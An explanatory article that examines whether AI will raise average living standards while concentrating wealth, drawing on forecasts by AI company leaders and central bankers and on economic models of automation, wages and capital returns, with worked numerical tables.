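# Will AI make the rich much richer while average living standards rise?

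## What the claim says and how it is measured

Many economists and AI company leaders expect advanced artificial intelligence to let an economy produce far more with the same number of people. Many of them also expect most of the new wealth to go to a small group, mainly the owners of AI companies and of the chips and buildings that AI runs on, along with some people whose skills stay scarce. Together, these expectations form the claim that AI will make societies richer on average while the rich pull further ahead of everyone else.

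The claim is that AI raises both average living standards and the share of wealth that the richest households hold. Either could happen without the other. If AI lifted every household's income and wealth by half, living standards would rise a great deal but the richest households' share would stay the same. If companies mostly used AI to replace staff with software that was only slightly cheaper, income would shift from workers to owners and the economy would barely grow. Researchers therefore cannot infer that wealth is becoming more concentrated from growth figures alone, or how most people live from the size of the largest fortunes.

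### The measures

Income is what a household receives in a year, from wages and from what it owns. Wealth is what it owns minus what it owes. The two can diverge for long periods. If an AI company's share price doubles, its owners are wealthier that day, even if the company has never paid a dividend and won't for years. An AI boom may therefore change the wealth statistics well before it changes the income statistics.

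"Average" usually refers to the mean, which is total income divided by the number of households. The median is the income of the household in the middle. The mean rises whenever total income rises, no matter who receives the gain, while the median changes only if incomes change for households near the middle. Both figures must be adjusted for prices to reflect living standards, since a 5% raise buys nothing extra if prices also rise by 5%.

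The simplest measure of concentration is a top share, the percentage of all income or wealth that goes to the richest 10%, 1% or 0.1% of households. For example, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), said in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), that the highest-earning fifth of US households received 52% of all income in 2024 and the lowest fifth received 3%. The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole distribution in one number, from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one household has everything). In an economy with only two income levels, it equals the richer group's share of income minus its share of households.

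The labor share is the part of total income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and companies. Economists watch the labor share because automation may lower it, but it doesn't measure inequality between households. A shift from wages to profits matters for inequality because capital ownership is so uneven. If every household owned an equal slice of the country's capital, the shift would leave each with the same total income as before.

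### Ten households

Suppose an economy has ten households. All ten do the same work for $60,000 a year, but one also receives $400,000 a year from owning the companies, for a total of $460,000. AI then raises total income by half. The table compares two ways of dividing it.

| | Before AI | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each of the nine | $60,000 | $66,000 | $57,000 |
| Income of the tenth | $460,000 | $906,000 | $987,000 |
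| Mean | $100,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Median | $60,000 | $66,000 | $57,000 |
| Top household's share | 46% | 60% | 66% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Labor share | 60% | 44% | 38% |

In both cases the mean rises by 50% and the top share rises sharply, so both satisfy the claim as people usually word it. In case A, nine households get a 10% raise but collect only $54,000 of the $500,000 in new income. In case B, the same nine take a 5% cut, and the tenth household gains $527,000, which is more than the economy's entire growth. Only the median clearly separates the two cases, because the top share and the Gini coefficient rise by similar amounts in both.

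The last row shows that the labor share can fall while pay rises. In case A it drops by 16 percentage points even though every worker gets a raise, because profits grow much faster than wages. Treating a falling labor share as evidence of falling pay is therefore a common mistake, and one has to look at wages directly to know whether pay rose or fell.

The top two of these ten households happen to receive 52% of the income, the same share as the top fifth in the United States in 2024. The bottom two receive 12%, far more than the 3% that went to the bottom fifth in the United States. Wealth is more unequal than income, and estimates of it vary with the source. Barr put the top tenth's share of US wealth at 59% in July and at nearly three-quarters in November, citing different Federal Reserve data each time. A comparison over time has to use a single data series, because a change of source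 may be mistaken for a real change in inequality.

### Three proposed mechanisms

Most arguments that AI will concentrate wealth rely on at least one of three mechanisms. The oldest is the ownership of capital. The economist David Friedman explains in *How Can AI Make Us Worse Off?* that when a self-driving truck replaces a truck driver, capital takes the place of labor, so the return on capital rises and the return on labor falls. This benefits people with savings and hurts those who have only their work to sell. Friedman traces this effect back to David Ricardo, who wrote more than two hundred years ago.

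Another mechanism is the scarcity of skilled people. If AI makes a few experts much more productive but cannot replace them, employers will bid up those experts' pay, while workers whose skills AI can copy will lose bargaining power.

The third is a winner-take-most market, in which one or a few sellers end up with most of the sales and profit. Barr, drawing on work by economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, pointed out that companies that already have the most data and computing power have an advantage in developing AI. AI also helps build the next generation of AI, which may make a leading company harder to catch than in earlier computing industries.

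These mechanisms would show up in different measures. Scarce skills could widen pay gaps a great deal without lowering the labor share, because the winners are workers. Gains to capital could lower the labor share without changing pay inequality among workers. A winner-take-most market should show up in the profits of particular companies. Such a market might not emerge even if AI replaced a great many workers, provided that competition forced AI prices down and passed the savings to customers.

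### Who makes the claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an early version of this claim in the essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (Altman, 2021). He predicted that AI would "create phenomenal wealth" as the price of many kinds of labor fell toward zero. Much of the gain in living standards would come from lower prices. For example, a house that robots build from local materials would cost little more than renting the robots. But he also expected power to shift from labor to capital, and wrote that without new policy "most people will end up worse off than they are today." In the ten-household example, he predicts case B unless governments act.

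Altman's remedy was an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult citizen would receive an equal part. Altman assumed that US companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and private land, worth about $30 trillion, would both double in value over a decade and lose 15% because of the tax. On those assumptions, each of 250 million adults would get about $13,500 a year. Altman's optimism about ordinary people depended heavily on this redistribution. He expected new jobs, but thought many of them would create little economic value in today's sense.

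OpenAI warned again in an April 2026 policy blueprint that AI might make wealth and power "more concentrated" when the gains ought to be spread, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a stark version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He suggested that AI could sustain economic growth of 10–20% a year, compared with the 2% or so typical of rich countries. He also predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and feared that some people would form an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'". Amodei thought this shock would differ from earlier ones because AI covers so much of what people can do. Farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to factories, but a graduate who loses a finance job to AI may find that AI has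 also reached consulting and law.

Amodei compared today's largest fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, which was about 2% of US GDP. That share would be some $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's fortune, at roughly $700 billion, was already larger. Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses with about $3 trillion in annual revenue. Investors might value them at $30 trillion, and some personal fortunes would run "well into the trillions". Amodei called the danger "a level of wealth concentration that will break society."

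The Rockefeller comparison divides a fortune, which builds up over a lifetime, by what the country produces in a single year, so it isn't a top share. American households' total wealth is several times annual GDP, so a fortune equal to 2% of GDP is a much smaller share of that wealth. The $30 trillion figure depends on investors paying ten dollars for each dollar of yearly revenue. If that ratio fell, the fortunes would shrink even if AI's capabilities didn't change.

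In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described the risk of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". The usual worry about redistribution is that it slows growth, but Amodei suspected that AI might make growth so robust that sharing it becomes the harder problem, and argued that fast growth should itself supply the tax base. The arithmetic of case B gives this some support, since a tax of about 5% on the tenth household's gain would bring the other nine back to where they started. Amodei also raised the question of whether a government could collect such a tax from people with that much influence.

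Altman and Amodei know the technology well, but both run companies that would be extremely valuable if they are right, and forecasting enormous wealth from AI also helps promote it. (Amodei and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.) People outside the industry share some of their expectations, which gives the forecasts some support. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement warning that AI could bring a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The more than 200 signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates and some technology leaders. As Queenie Wong of the Los Angeles Times reported in *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*, the statement mentions both "major gains in living standards" and large-scale job losses as possibilities. The signatories call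 for preparation but do not predict that both will happen.

Some people take a position only on growth. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a conference in November that AI could speed up the production of new ideas and so keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). He also warned of widespread job loss, and of a slump if the returns on AI investment disappoint.

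### Who doubts it

The economist Paul Krugman accepts that AI will concentrate wealth but is much less sure that workers will share in the growth. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argued that spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. Data centers employ very few people per dollar invested, so this shift lowers the demand for labor even if AI never replaces anyone. Krugman expected slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment, though he thought real wages could conceivably fall. Because the construction boom itself would cause these effects, they could begin before AI had automated much work and might fade when the boom ends.

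People also disagree about whether inequality would rise or stay the same. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge, that once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich through a job or a business. In this scenario, everyone also has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same rate of return, so all existing fortunes grow in proportion. The economy might grow very quickly, but each family's place in the wealth ranking would be permanent, and the share of wealth held by the richest would not rise. For AI to raise that share, the rich must earn higher returns, save more of their income, or own more of the assets that AI makes valuable.

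Barr is the most openly undecided. In the July speech, Barr described two scenarios. In the hopeful one, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity, small businesses get the same tools as large ones, and less experienced workers improve the most. Average living standards rise and inequality may even narrow, so the claim is right about growth but wrong about concentration. In the other scenario, a few AI companies dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners. Total wealth still grows, but businesses with poorer access to AI fall steadily further behind. Barr called this second outcome a possibility to explore, not a prediction.

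Barr repeated the pair at Yale University in November, with more emphasis on preparing for trouble. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes the speech: "No one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared." The labor share had reached a record low by then, but Barr saw relatively little displacement of workers by AI so far, except for signs of it among young and inexperienced workers. According to the news agency IANS (2026), Barr thought the outcome would depend on competition between AI companies, on workers' bargaining power, and on whether AI replaced people or made them more productive. Barr also thought that competition had kept access fairly broad so far, and that some businesses might never need the most advanced systems because smaller language models could do most of what they wanted.

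## Theory: when automation raises wages and when it lowers them

Barr thought the outcome would depend partly on whether AI replaces people or makes them more productive. Economists study that question with simplified models of production. Wages rise in some of these models and collapse in others, depending on a few assumptions.

### More capital for each worker

The standard starting point is a formula that turns capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labor L into output Y:

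Y = A × [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here A is the general level of technology and a is the weight of capital in production. The formula is called the constant-elasticity production function, after σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor. If σ is close to zero, a machine without an operator is nearly useless, while if σ is very large, machines and workers are interchangeable.

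In a competitive market, companies hire until the wage w equals what one more worker adds to output, and they buy machines until the yearly cost of a machine, r, equals what one more machine adds. Differentiating the formula gives both amounts:

w = (1 − a)·A^ρ·(Y/L)^(1 − ρ)

r = a·A^ρ·(Y/K)^(1 − ρ)

Total capital income is r times K, and total labor income is w times L. In the ratio of the two, Y and A cancel out:

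capital income ÷ labor income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

More capital per worker raises the capital share if σ is above 1, which makes ρ positive. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and adding capital lowers the capital share, because the return on each machine drops faster than the number of machines grows.

Suppose each worker produces $90,000 a year, of which $60,000 is wages and $30,000 goes to the owners of capital. The capital share is one third, and the ratio of capital income to wages is 1/2. Now capital per worker doubles and nothing else changes. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio halves to 1/4 and the capital share falls to 20%. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of 2, to 0.71, and the capital share rises to 41%.

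| | Before | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | $90,000 | $108,000 | $113,400 | $116,600 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $86,400 | $75,600 | $68,300 |
| Capital income per worker | $30,000 | $21,600 | $37,800 | $48,300 |
| Capital share | 33% | 20% | 33% | 41% |

The wage rises in every column. With σ = 2, it rises by 14%, but workers' share of income falls because capital income rises by 61%. Even if machines and workers were perfectly interchangeable, extra machines would not change the wage. So in this model, buying more of the same kinds of capital cannot lower wages. Wages can fall only if machines become able to do work that only people could do before.

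### Moving tasks from people to machines

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it have to compete for the remaining tasks. This displacement effect always lowers labor's share of income. But the machine also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more people for the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. New tasks may also emerge in which people have the advantage, and these always raise both labor's share of income and the demand for labor.

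Whether automation raises the wage therefore depends on how much money it saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" if it displaces workers but saves little. Suppose the labor share is 60%, and machines take over tasks that make up 3% of all costs, which cuts the labor share to 57%. The wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so output has to rise by about 5% to keep the wage from falling. Assume also that each task's share of total spending is fixed and that the capital stock cannot grow right away. If the machines are 30% cheaper than the workers they replace, output rises by only 0.9% and the wage falls by about 4%. If they cost a tenth as much as the workers, output rises by 7% and the wage by nearly 2%. The wage stays the same if the machines cost roughly a sixth as much as the workers.

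The wage loss in the 30% case might not last. Automation raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. If investors keep adding capital until the return is back where it started, the capital stock grows by about 15%, and the wage ends up about 2% above its original level.

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) prove a general version of this. They assume competition, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and a constant interest rate. New technology then raises the average wage, as long as investment goods such as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Roughly, existing capital earns no more than before and new capital earns only what it adds, so the rest of the gain must go to workers. The proof compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it does not show how long a slump might last. Many workers could also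 lose even if the average wage rises, though everyone gains in the end if people can move freely between occupations.

The proof fails if the interest rate rises permanently, if the owners of some other scarce input, such as a rare metal, capture the gain, or if companies use new market power to raise their markups.

It is less clear how much new tasks will help workers. Using industry-level data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slow employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine small tasks that already existed. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output to ask for, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again, all of which people did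 before chatbots. If AI could do each small task, it could probably do the new job too, so on this view new tasks protect workers only while there are small tasks AI can't do.

### The labor share that maximizes pay

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. When people do nearly everything, automation puts plentiful capital to better use, and output grows enough to more than offset labor's smaller share, so wages rise. But if capital per worker stays the same and the labor share keeps falling toward zero, the wage eventually falls toward zero too. Countries with a labor share above the wage-maximizing level would raise average pay by automating more.

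Autor and Kausik estimate that all twelve rich countries they studied are in that position. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the labor share (for example, from 60% to 59.4%) would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They also credit the falling labor share with about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They estimate that a slight rise in the labor share after 1995 held wage growth back by about 6% in the other eleven countries.

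The estimates deserve less confidence than the theorem because they depend on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of the formula, with σ = 1, the best labor share is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour of work. With $200 of capital per hour, that is 19%. Measuring the same capital in cents gives 10%, and measuring it in thousands of dollars gives 100%, meaning no automation at all. The function that Autor and Kausik fit is more general but has the same problem, since it in effect assumes that one dollar of capital can replace one hour of work. Fixing this would require evidence on how much machinery it takes to do a worker's tasks.

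Autor and Kausik also caution that if the labor share falls because companies gain market power, wages should fall too. And the average wage can rise while pay falls in some industries.

### When machines can do every job

Korinek and Suh study what happens as AI approaches full automation. They rank tasks by how much computing they require, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, output is

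Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ)·K^ρ + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the earlier production function, except that automation now shifts weight from labor to capital. In their simulations, Korinek and Suh set both σ and A to 0.5 and start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61% of tasks automated. The table uses their formula with that capital stock and varies only the share of tasks machines can do.

| Tasks machines can do | 40% | 61% (start) | 70% | 82% or more |
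|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1.27 | 2.14 | 2.54 | 2.80 |
| Wage | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Labor share | 91% | 66% | 46% | 18% |
| Yearly return on capital, before wear and tear | 2% | 16% | 30% | 50% |

As machines become able to do more tasks, the wage rises at first and then falls by nearly two thirds, while output keeps growing. The wage reaches its lowest point well before machines can do everything. Once they can do more than 82% of tasks, there is too little human-only work to occupy everyone, so some people do jobs that machines could also do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine would cost.

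In reality the capital stock would grow, which would make labor scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep growing in the long run as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster than that, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. Wages grow fastest when the share shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by 12% a year, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so workers would earn far more while their share of income fell toward zero.

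Korinek and Suh simulate several futures. If the human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year, wages and output both grow by about 2% a year, as they have in the past. If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then, while output growth climbs to 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages then collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again. These simulations are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the 18% growth rate in particular depends on a fully automated economy in which a machine pays for itself in two years.

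*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a gentler conclusion about the same limit. Restrepo supposes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, or compute, and that compute grows without limit. An accountant's hourly wage then settles at the value of what the compute needed to replace that hour of work could produce elsewhere. Output keeps growing with compute but the wage doesn't, so labor's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers might eventually reach 10^54. All human brains together would perform at most about 10^28, so nearly all income would go to the owners of compute.

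Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a small, representative group of workers left the AI economy and produced things the old way, they would earn the old wage. In a competitive economy, their leaving can't raise total output, so they must have been adding at least that much in the AI economy. Competition pays workers what they add, so they were already earning at least the old wage.

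The two results differ because of what the departing workers need to take with them. In Restrepo's proof, skill and compute are the only scarce inputs and the old economy uses no compute, so workers can leave with everything they need. Korinek and Suh's workers start out with a large stock of machines, and nearly two thirds of their starting wage depends on having it. After full automation that capital earns 50% a year instead of 16%, so nobody would lend it to a human-only community on the old terms. Without capital, these workers would earn 0.5, the same as after full automation. The models therefore give the same result for people who work without machines, but different results for people who already use machines that someone else could put to better use. Caselli and Manning's proof fails in Korinek and Suh's model because it requires a constant return on capital.

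Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production needs other scarce inputs, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and that it's unclear whether workers would gain by going from here to full automation. A world with no automation may therefore be the wrong comparison. Korinek and Suh's starting position seems closer to reality, because most people already work with a good deal of capital.

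A lasting shortage of some natural resource would hurt wages. When Korinek and Suh add a mineral that earns 10% of all income to their slow scenario, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people. But if AI also automates research and speeds up invention, A keeps rising, and wages can grow again after a collapse.

In all of these cases, wages collapse but total income does not. Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that owns all the capital, and its income rises as its wage falls. Actual households own very different amounts of capital.

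### Work that stays human

If some essential work can instead never be automated at any price, wages for it would rise sharply. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, unlimited capital would push the wage from $60,000 to $135,000, and labor would end up with all of the income. The economist Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compares capital to hammers. When there aren't enough hands to use them, the hammers lose value and the hands become more valuable. If AI leaves labor as a bottleneck for some important goods, labor's share of income could even rise.

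The same bottleneck limits growth. In that example, unlimited capital raises output by only 50%. For wages and output both to keep growing quickly, human work has to shrink steadily without ever disappearing. Korinek and Suh show that a government could achieve this by slowing automation, or that society might do so by reserving jobs such as priest and judge for people. In their simulation, wages then grow exponentially, but output is eventually only a tiny fraction of what full automation would have allowed.

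No job is clearly safe from automation. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, for instance with an AI therapist that is always available and draws on the skill of the best human therapists. People may still do work that the economy can grow without, such as hospitality or crafts, but their pay could not exceed the cost of automating it. Thompson and colleagues reply that some work is valuable because a person does it. Few people would watch machines play sports in place of athletes, however much compute the machines had.

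It is also unclear how many people could do the remaining work. If everyone could, competition would spread the higher wages widely. But Korinek and Suh also consider a case in which workers differ in the hardest task they can do. In that case, once AI passes a worker's limit, that worker earns only what a machine would cost, while a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns more and more.

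Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar split without full automation, in a model where building AI takes labor. As AI improves, pay falls for the workers it replaces, such as routine coders and translators. Pay for people like doctors and teachers, who use AI but don't compete with it, rises in line with GDP. Pay for machine learning engineers and others needed to build AI rises faster than GDP. During this transition, the pay gap between AI builders and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, so training more engineers would not narrow it.

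### What past data can tell us about σ

Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and problems with method.

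If capital per worker doubled from the earlier starting point, the capital share would fall from 33% to 31% with an elasticity of 0.87, but to 9% with an elasticity of 0.3. All of these values are below 1, which implies that accumulating capital lowers its share of income. Trammell adds some indirect evidence. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, and inventors mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. The best-known dissenter is Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that the elasticity has long been above 1. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced AI and robots.

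The past estimates may not carry over to AI because they describe machines that needed people to run them. A tractor needs a driver, so a second tractor is of little use to a farmer working alone. Buying a robot that could do everything a farmhand does would be more like hiring another farmhand. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) therefore models robots as a separate kind of capital that replaces labor more easily than traditional capital does. In this model, automation increases both growth and inequality under a wide range of assumptions.

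In Korinek and Suh's model, a low elasticity (σ), even if correctly measured, does not protect workers once AI can do enough of the tasks. The point at which people and machines become interchangeable depends on capital per worker, not on σ. With σ at 0.2 and ten units of capital per worker, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

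## Theory: how higher returns on capital concentrate wealth

When automation shifts income from workers to owners, the effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital. Ownership changes over time as some fortunes grow and others disappear. Thomas Piketty made the best-known argument that ownership tends to concentrate.

### Piketty's argument and the evidence against it

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a major war destroys it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, because they can pay for better managers and get into investments that small savers can't. As Trammell recounts, Piketty pointed to American university endowments, where the largest funds earned the highest returns between 1980 and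 2010.

Small differences in return compound into large differences in wealth. Suppose two families each start with $1 million and reinvest everything they earn. After 50 years, the family that earns 7% a year has $29.5 million and the one that earns 5% has $11.5 million. The larger fortune is about 2.6 times the smaller one and makes up 72% of their combined wealth. After a century, it is 6.6 times as large. Differences in saving have the same effect. A family that earned 7% but spent two percentage points of that return every year would fall behind as fast as the family that earned 5%.

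This example assumes that returns stay the same however much the rich save. Most economists expect returns to fall and wages to rise as capital accumulates, because machines need people to run them.

Piketty's evidence that returns on capital don't fall much as it accumulates came from Britain and France. In the mid-20th century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. Scarcer capital should have earned a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Trammell thinks the dip may have other explanations, including the unusually heavy regulation of capital in those decades.

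Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found a problem with how economists measured capital's share of income. Buildings, machines and software lose value every year, and owners must spend part of their income replacing them. Rognlie subtracted this depreciation for seven large developed economies. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes the main result, which is that capital's net share has risen since 1948, but all of the increase came from housing, and the combined contribution of all other sectors was zero or slightly negative. Equitable Growth's *Discussion of Matthew Rognlie* raises the possibility that much of the housing increase was a rise in the value of urban land. If so, saving by the rich can't explain that rise, because saving doesn't create more land.

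Depreciation also makes it harder for owners to gain by accumulating capital. Suppose machines earn 15% of their value a year and lose 10% to depreciation, which leaves owners with 5%. If the number of machines doubles and earnings per machine fall to 12%, total earnings rise by 60%. But owners keep only 2% on twice as much capital, so their net income falls by a fifth. Rognlie concluded that Piketty's mechanism needs a much higher elasticity of substitution than researchers have found.

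The correction matters especially for AI. Trammell cites an estimate that the processors used for AI lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. Gross profits from data centers therefore overstate how much richer their owners become.

In 2015, Rognlie saw no strong reason to expect capital's share outside housing to change much, and advised people worried about inequality to look at differences in pay instead, according to Brookings' *Inequality may not grow in the way Piketty predicts*. This advice assumed that capital would keep working much as it had.

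### How automation can keep returns high

Caselli and Manning's proof that automation raises the average wage relies on the return on capital going back to its old level. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) build a model in which the return stays higher. Each household in the model has a small chance each year of losing all its wealth and starting again with only its wages. These "dissipation shocks" represent business failures, heirs who spend everything, and deaths that end a family fortune.

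Because fortunes keep disappearing, households have to keep rebuilding the capital stock out of their wages, and they do so only if the return is high enough to make saving worthwhile. Automation makes capital more important relative to wages, so households must build up more capital from a smaller base of wages, and the return has to stay higher for them to do it. The supply of capital grows, but never enough to bring the return back to its old level. Households that avoid losses therefore compound their wealth faster and pull further ahead of everyone else.

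The result is a thicker upper tail, which means very large fortunes become more common. Benhabib and Bisin (2019), in *Skewed Wealth Distributions*, report that wealth has a thick upper tail in every country and period for which they have evidence. Under a rule from the economist Vilfredo Pareto that describes this shape, the fraction of households with more than x dollars is (m/x)^ζ, where m is the smallest fortune. If ζ is 2, a quarter as many households have more than $20 million as have more than $10 million. If ζ is 1.5, more than a third as many do. Wealth is therefore more concentrated at the top when 1/ζ is higher.

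In the simplest version of the model, Moll and colleagues find that

1/ζ = (r − d) / (θ × p) = net capital share

Here r is the yearly return on wealth and d is the rate at which households discount the future, so r − d is the reward for saving beyond what compensates them for waiting. θ measures how reluctant households are to spend less now to spend more later. A household's wealth grows at the rate (r − d)/θ unless the household loses everything, which happens with yearly probability p. (The paper writes ρ for d and σ for θ.) Concentration therefore depends on how fast surviving fortunes grow compared with how often fortunes are lost.

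The link to the net capital share follows from bookkeeping. When total wealth is steady, what households add each year must equal what they lose. They add (r − d)/θ times the sum of their capital K and the present value of their future wages, w/r. They lose p times K. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(r − d) / (θ × p) = rK / (rK + w)

The right-hand side is capital's share of income after depreciation. If everyone earns the same wage, the formula also gives the share of income that goes to the top.

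| Net capital share | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%'s share of income | 2.5% | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| Top 0.1%'s share of income | 0.4% | 3% | 25% | 50% |

Moll and colleagues did not apply the formula to net capital shares as high as 80% or 90%, and an economy might take many decades to settle at these levels. But the table shows how steeply concentration rises as labor's share gets small.

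A rising capital share also increases inequality because the rich already own more of the capital, but Moll and colleagues find that this effect is small if ownership stays the same. In 1980, the top 1% of US earners received about 15% of capital income and 8% of labor income, so moving one percentage point of national income from labor to capital would have raised their share of all income by only 0.07 points. Their actual share rose from 10% to 20% by 2012. In the model, most of the effect on inequality comes from ownership becoming more concentrated.

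### Testing the model against US data

With a realistic net capital share of about 20%, the simple formula predicts that the top 1% receive only 2.5% of income, far less than they actually do. Moll and colleagues therefore add luck in a fuller version of the model, where about 7% of households can invest in businesses whose returns vary from year to year. A few of these households do well many years in a row, which makes the tail much thicker. With a net capital share of 15%, for example, 1/ζ rises from 0.15 to 0.66.

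The theory requires returns to have risen, but the safe interest rate fell by about three percentage points between 1960 and 2020. Moll and colleagues reply that rich people's wealth is mostly in businesses, and the return on business capital rose by one to two points between 1970 and 2020. Rich investors also borrow about 30 cents for each dollar of their own money, so lower interest rates increased their returns. Overall, the return on their wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 points since the 1980s.

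Wealth concentration depends on how much faster the top fortunes grow than the economy does. Piketty summarized this gap as r − g, the return on wealth minus the growth rate. Moll and colleagues use a more general version and estimate that the gap has widened by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points since 1980, partly because growth slowed. Faster growth from AI would not necessarily narrow the gap, because in their model returns rise along with growth.

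Moll and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the automation of routine jobs had caused the entire fall in the US labor share between 1980 and 2014. They assumed that machines were 30% cheaper than the workers they replaced. 1/ζ rises from 0.54 to 0.65, which is roughly 70–75% of the actual increase. By the Pareto formula, this raises the top 1%'s share of income from about 12% to 20%. Incomes in the lower half fall by 5–10%, while those of the top 0.1% rise by 55%. If the return on capital instead goes back to its old level, the same automation raises incomes at every level by 10–18%. Whether automation helps nearly everyone or mostly the rich therefore depends heavily on how readily people supply more capital.

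This calculation shows only how much automation could explain, because higher markups or lower taxes on capital would concentrate wealth in the same way. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that markups also helped lower the labor share, and Equitable Growth's *Labor's share lost?* notes that Rognlie, too, linked changes in the capital share outside housing to markups. The model also produces change too slowly to match the US record, because a slightly higher return takes a long time to build a large fortune. And it leaves out changes in asset prices, so it can't describe people who become billionaires because investors suddenly value their AI company more highly.

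### What full automation would change

The main check on Piketty's spiral is that returns fall as capital accumulates. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, predicts that full automation will remove this check. If robots can build and run other robots, each new one stays useful however many already exist, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

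Trammell and Patel note that US wealth is already much more unequal than income, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

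But rich and poor people own different assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, and a cheap house can't help make chips or robots. Company shares stand to gain much more, and the rich own most of them. The wealthiest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded stock, while the bottom half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for this stock above 0.9.

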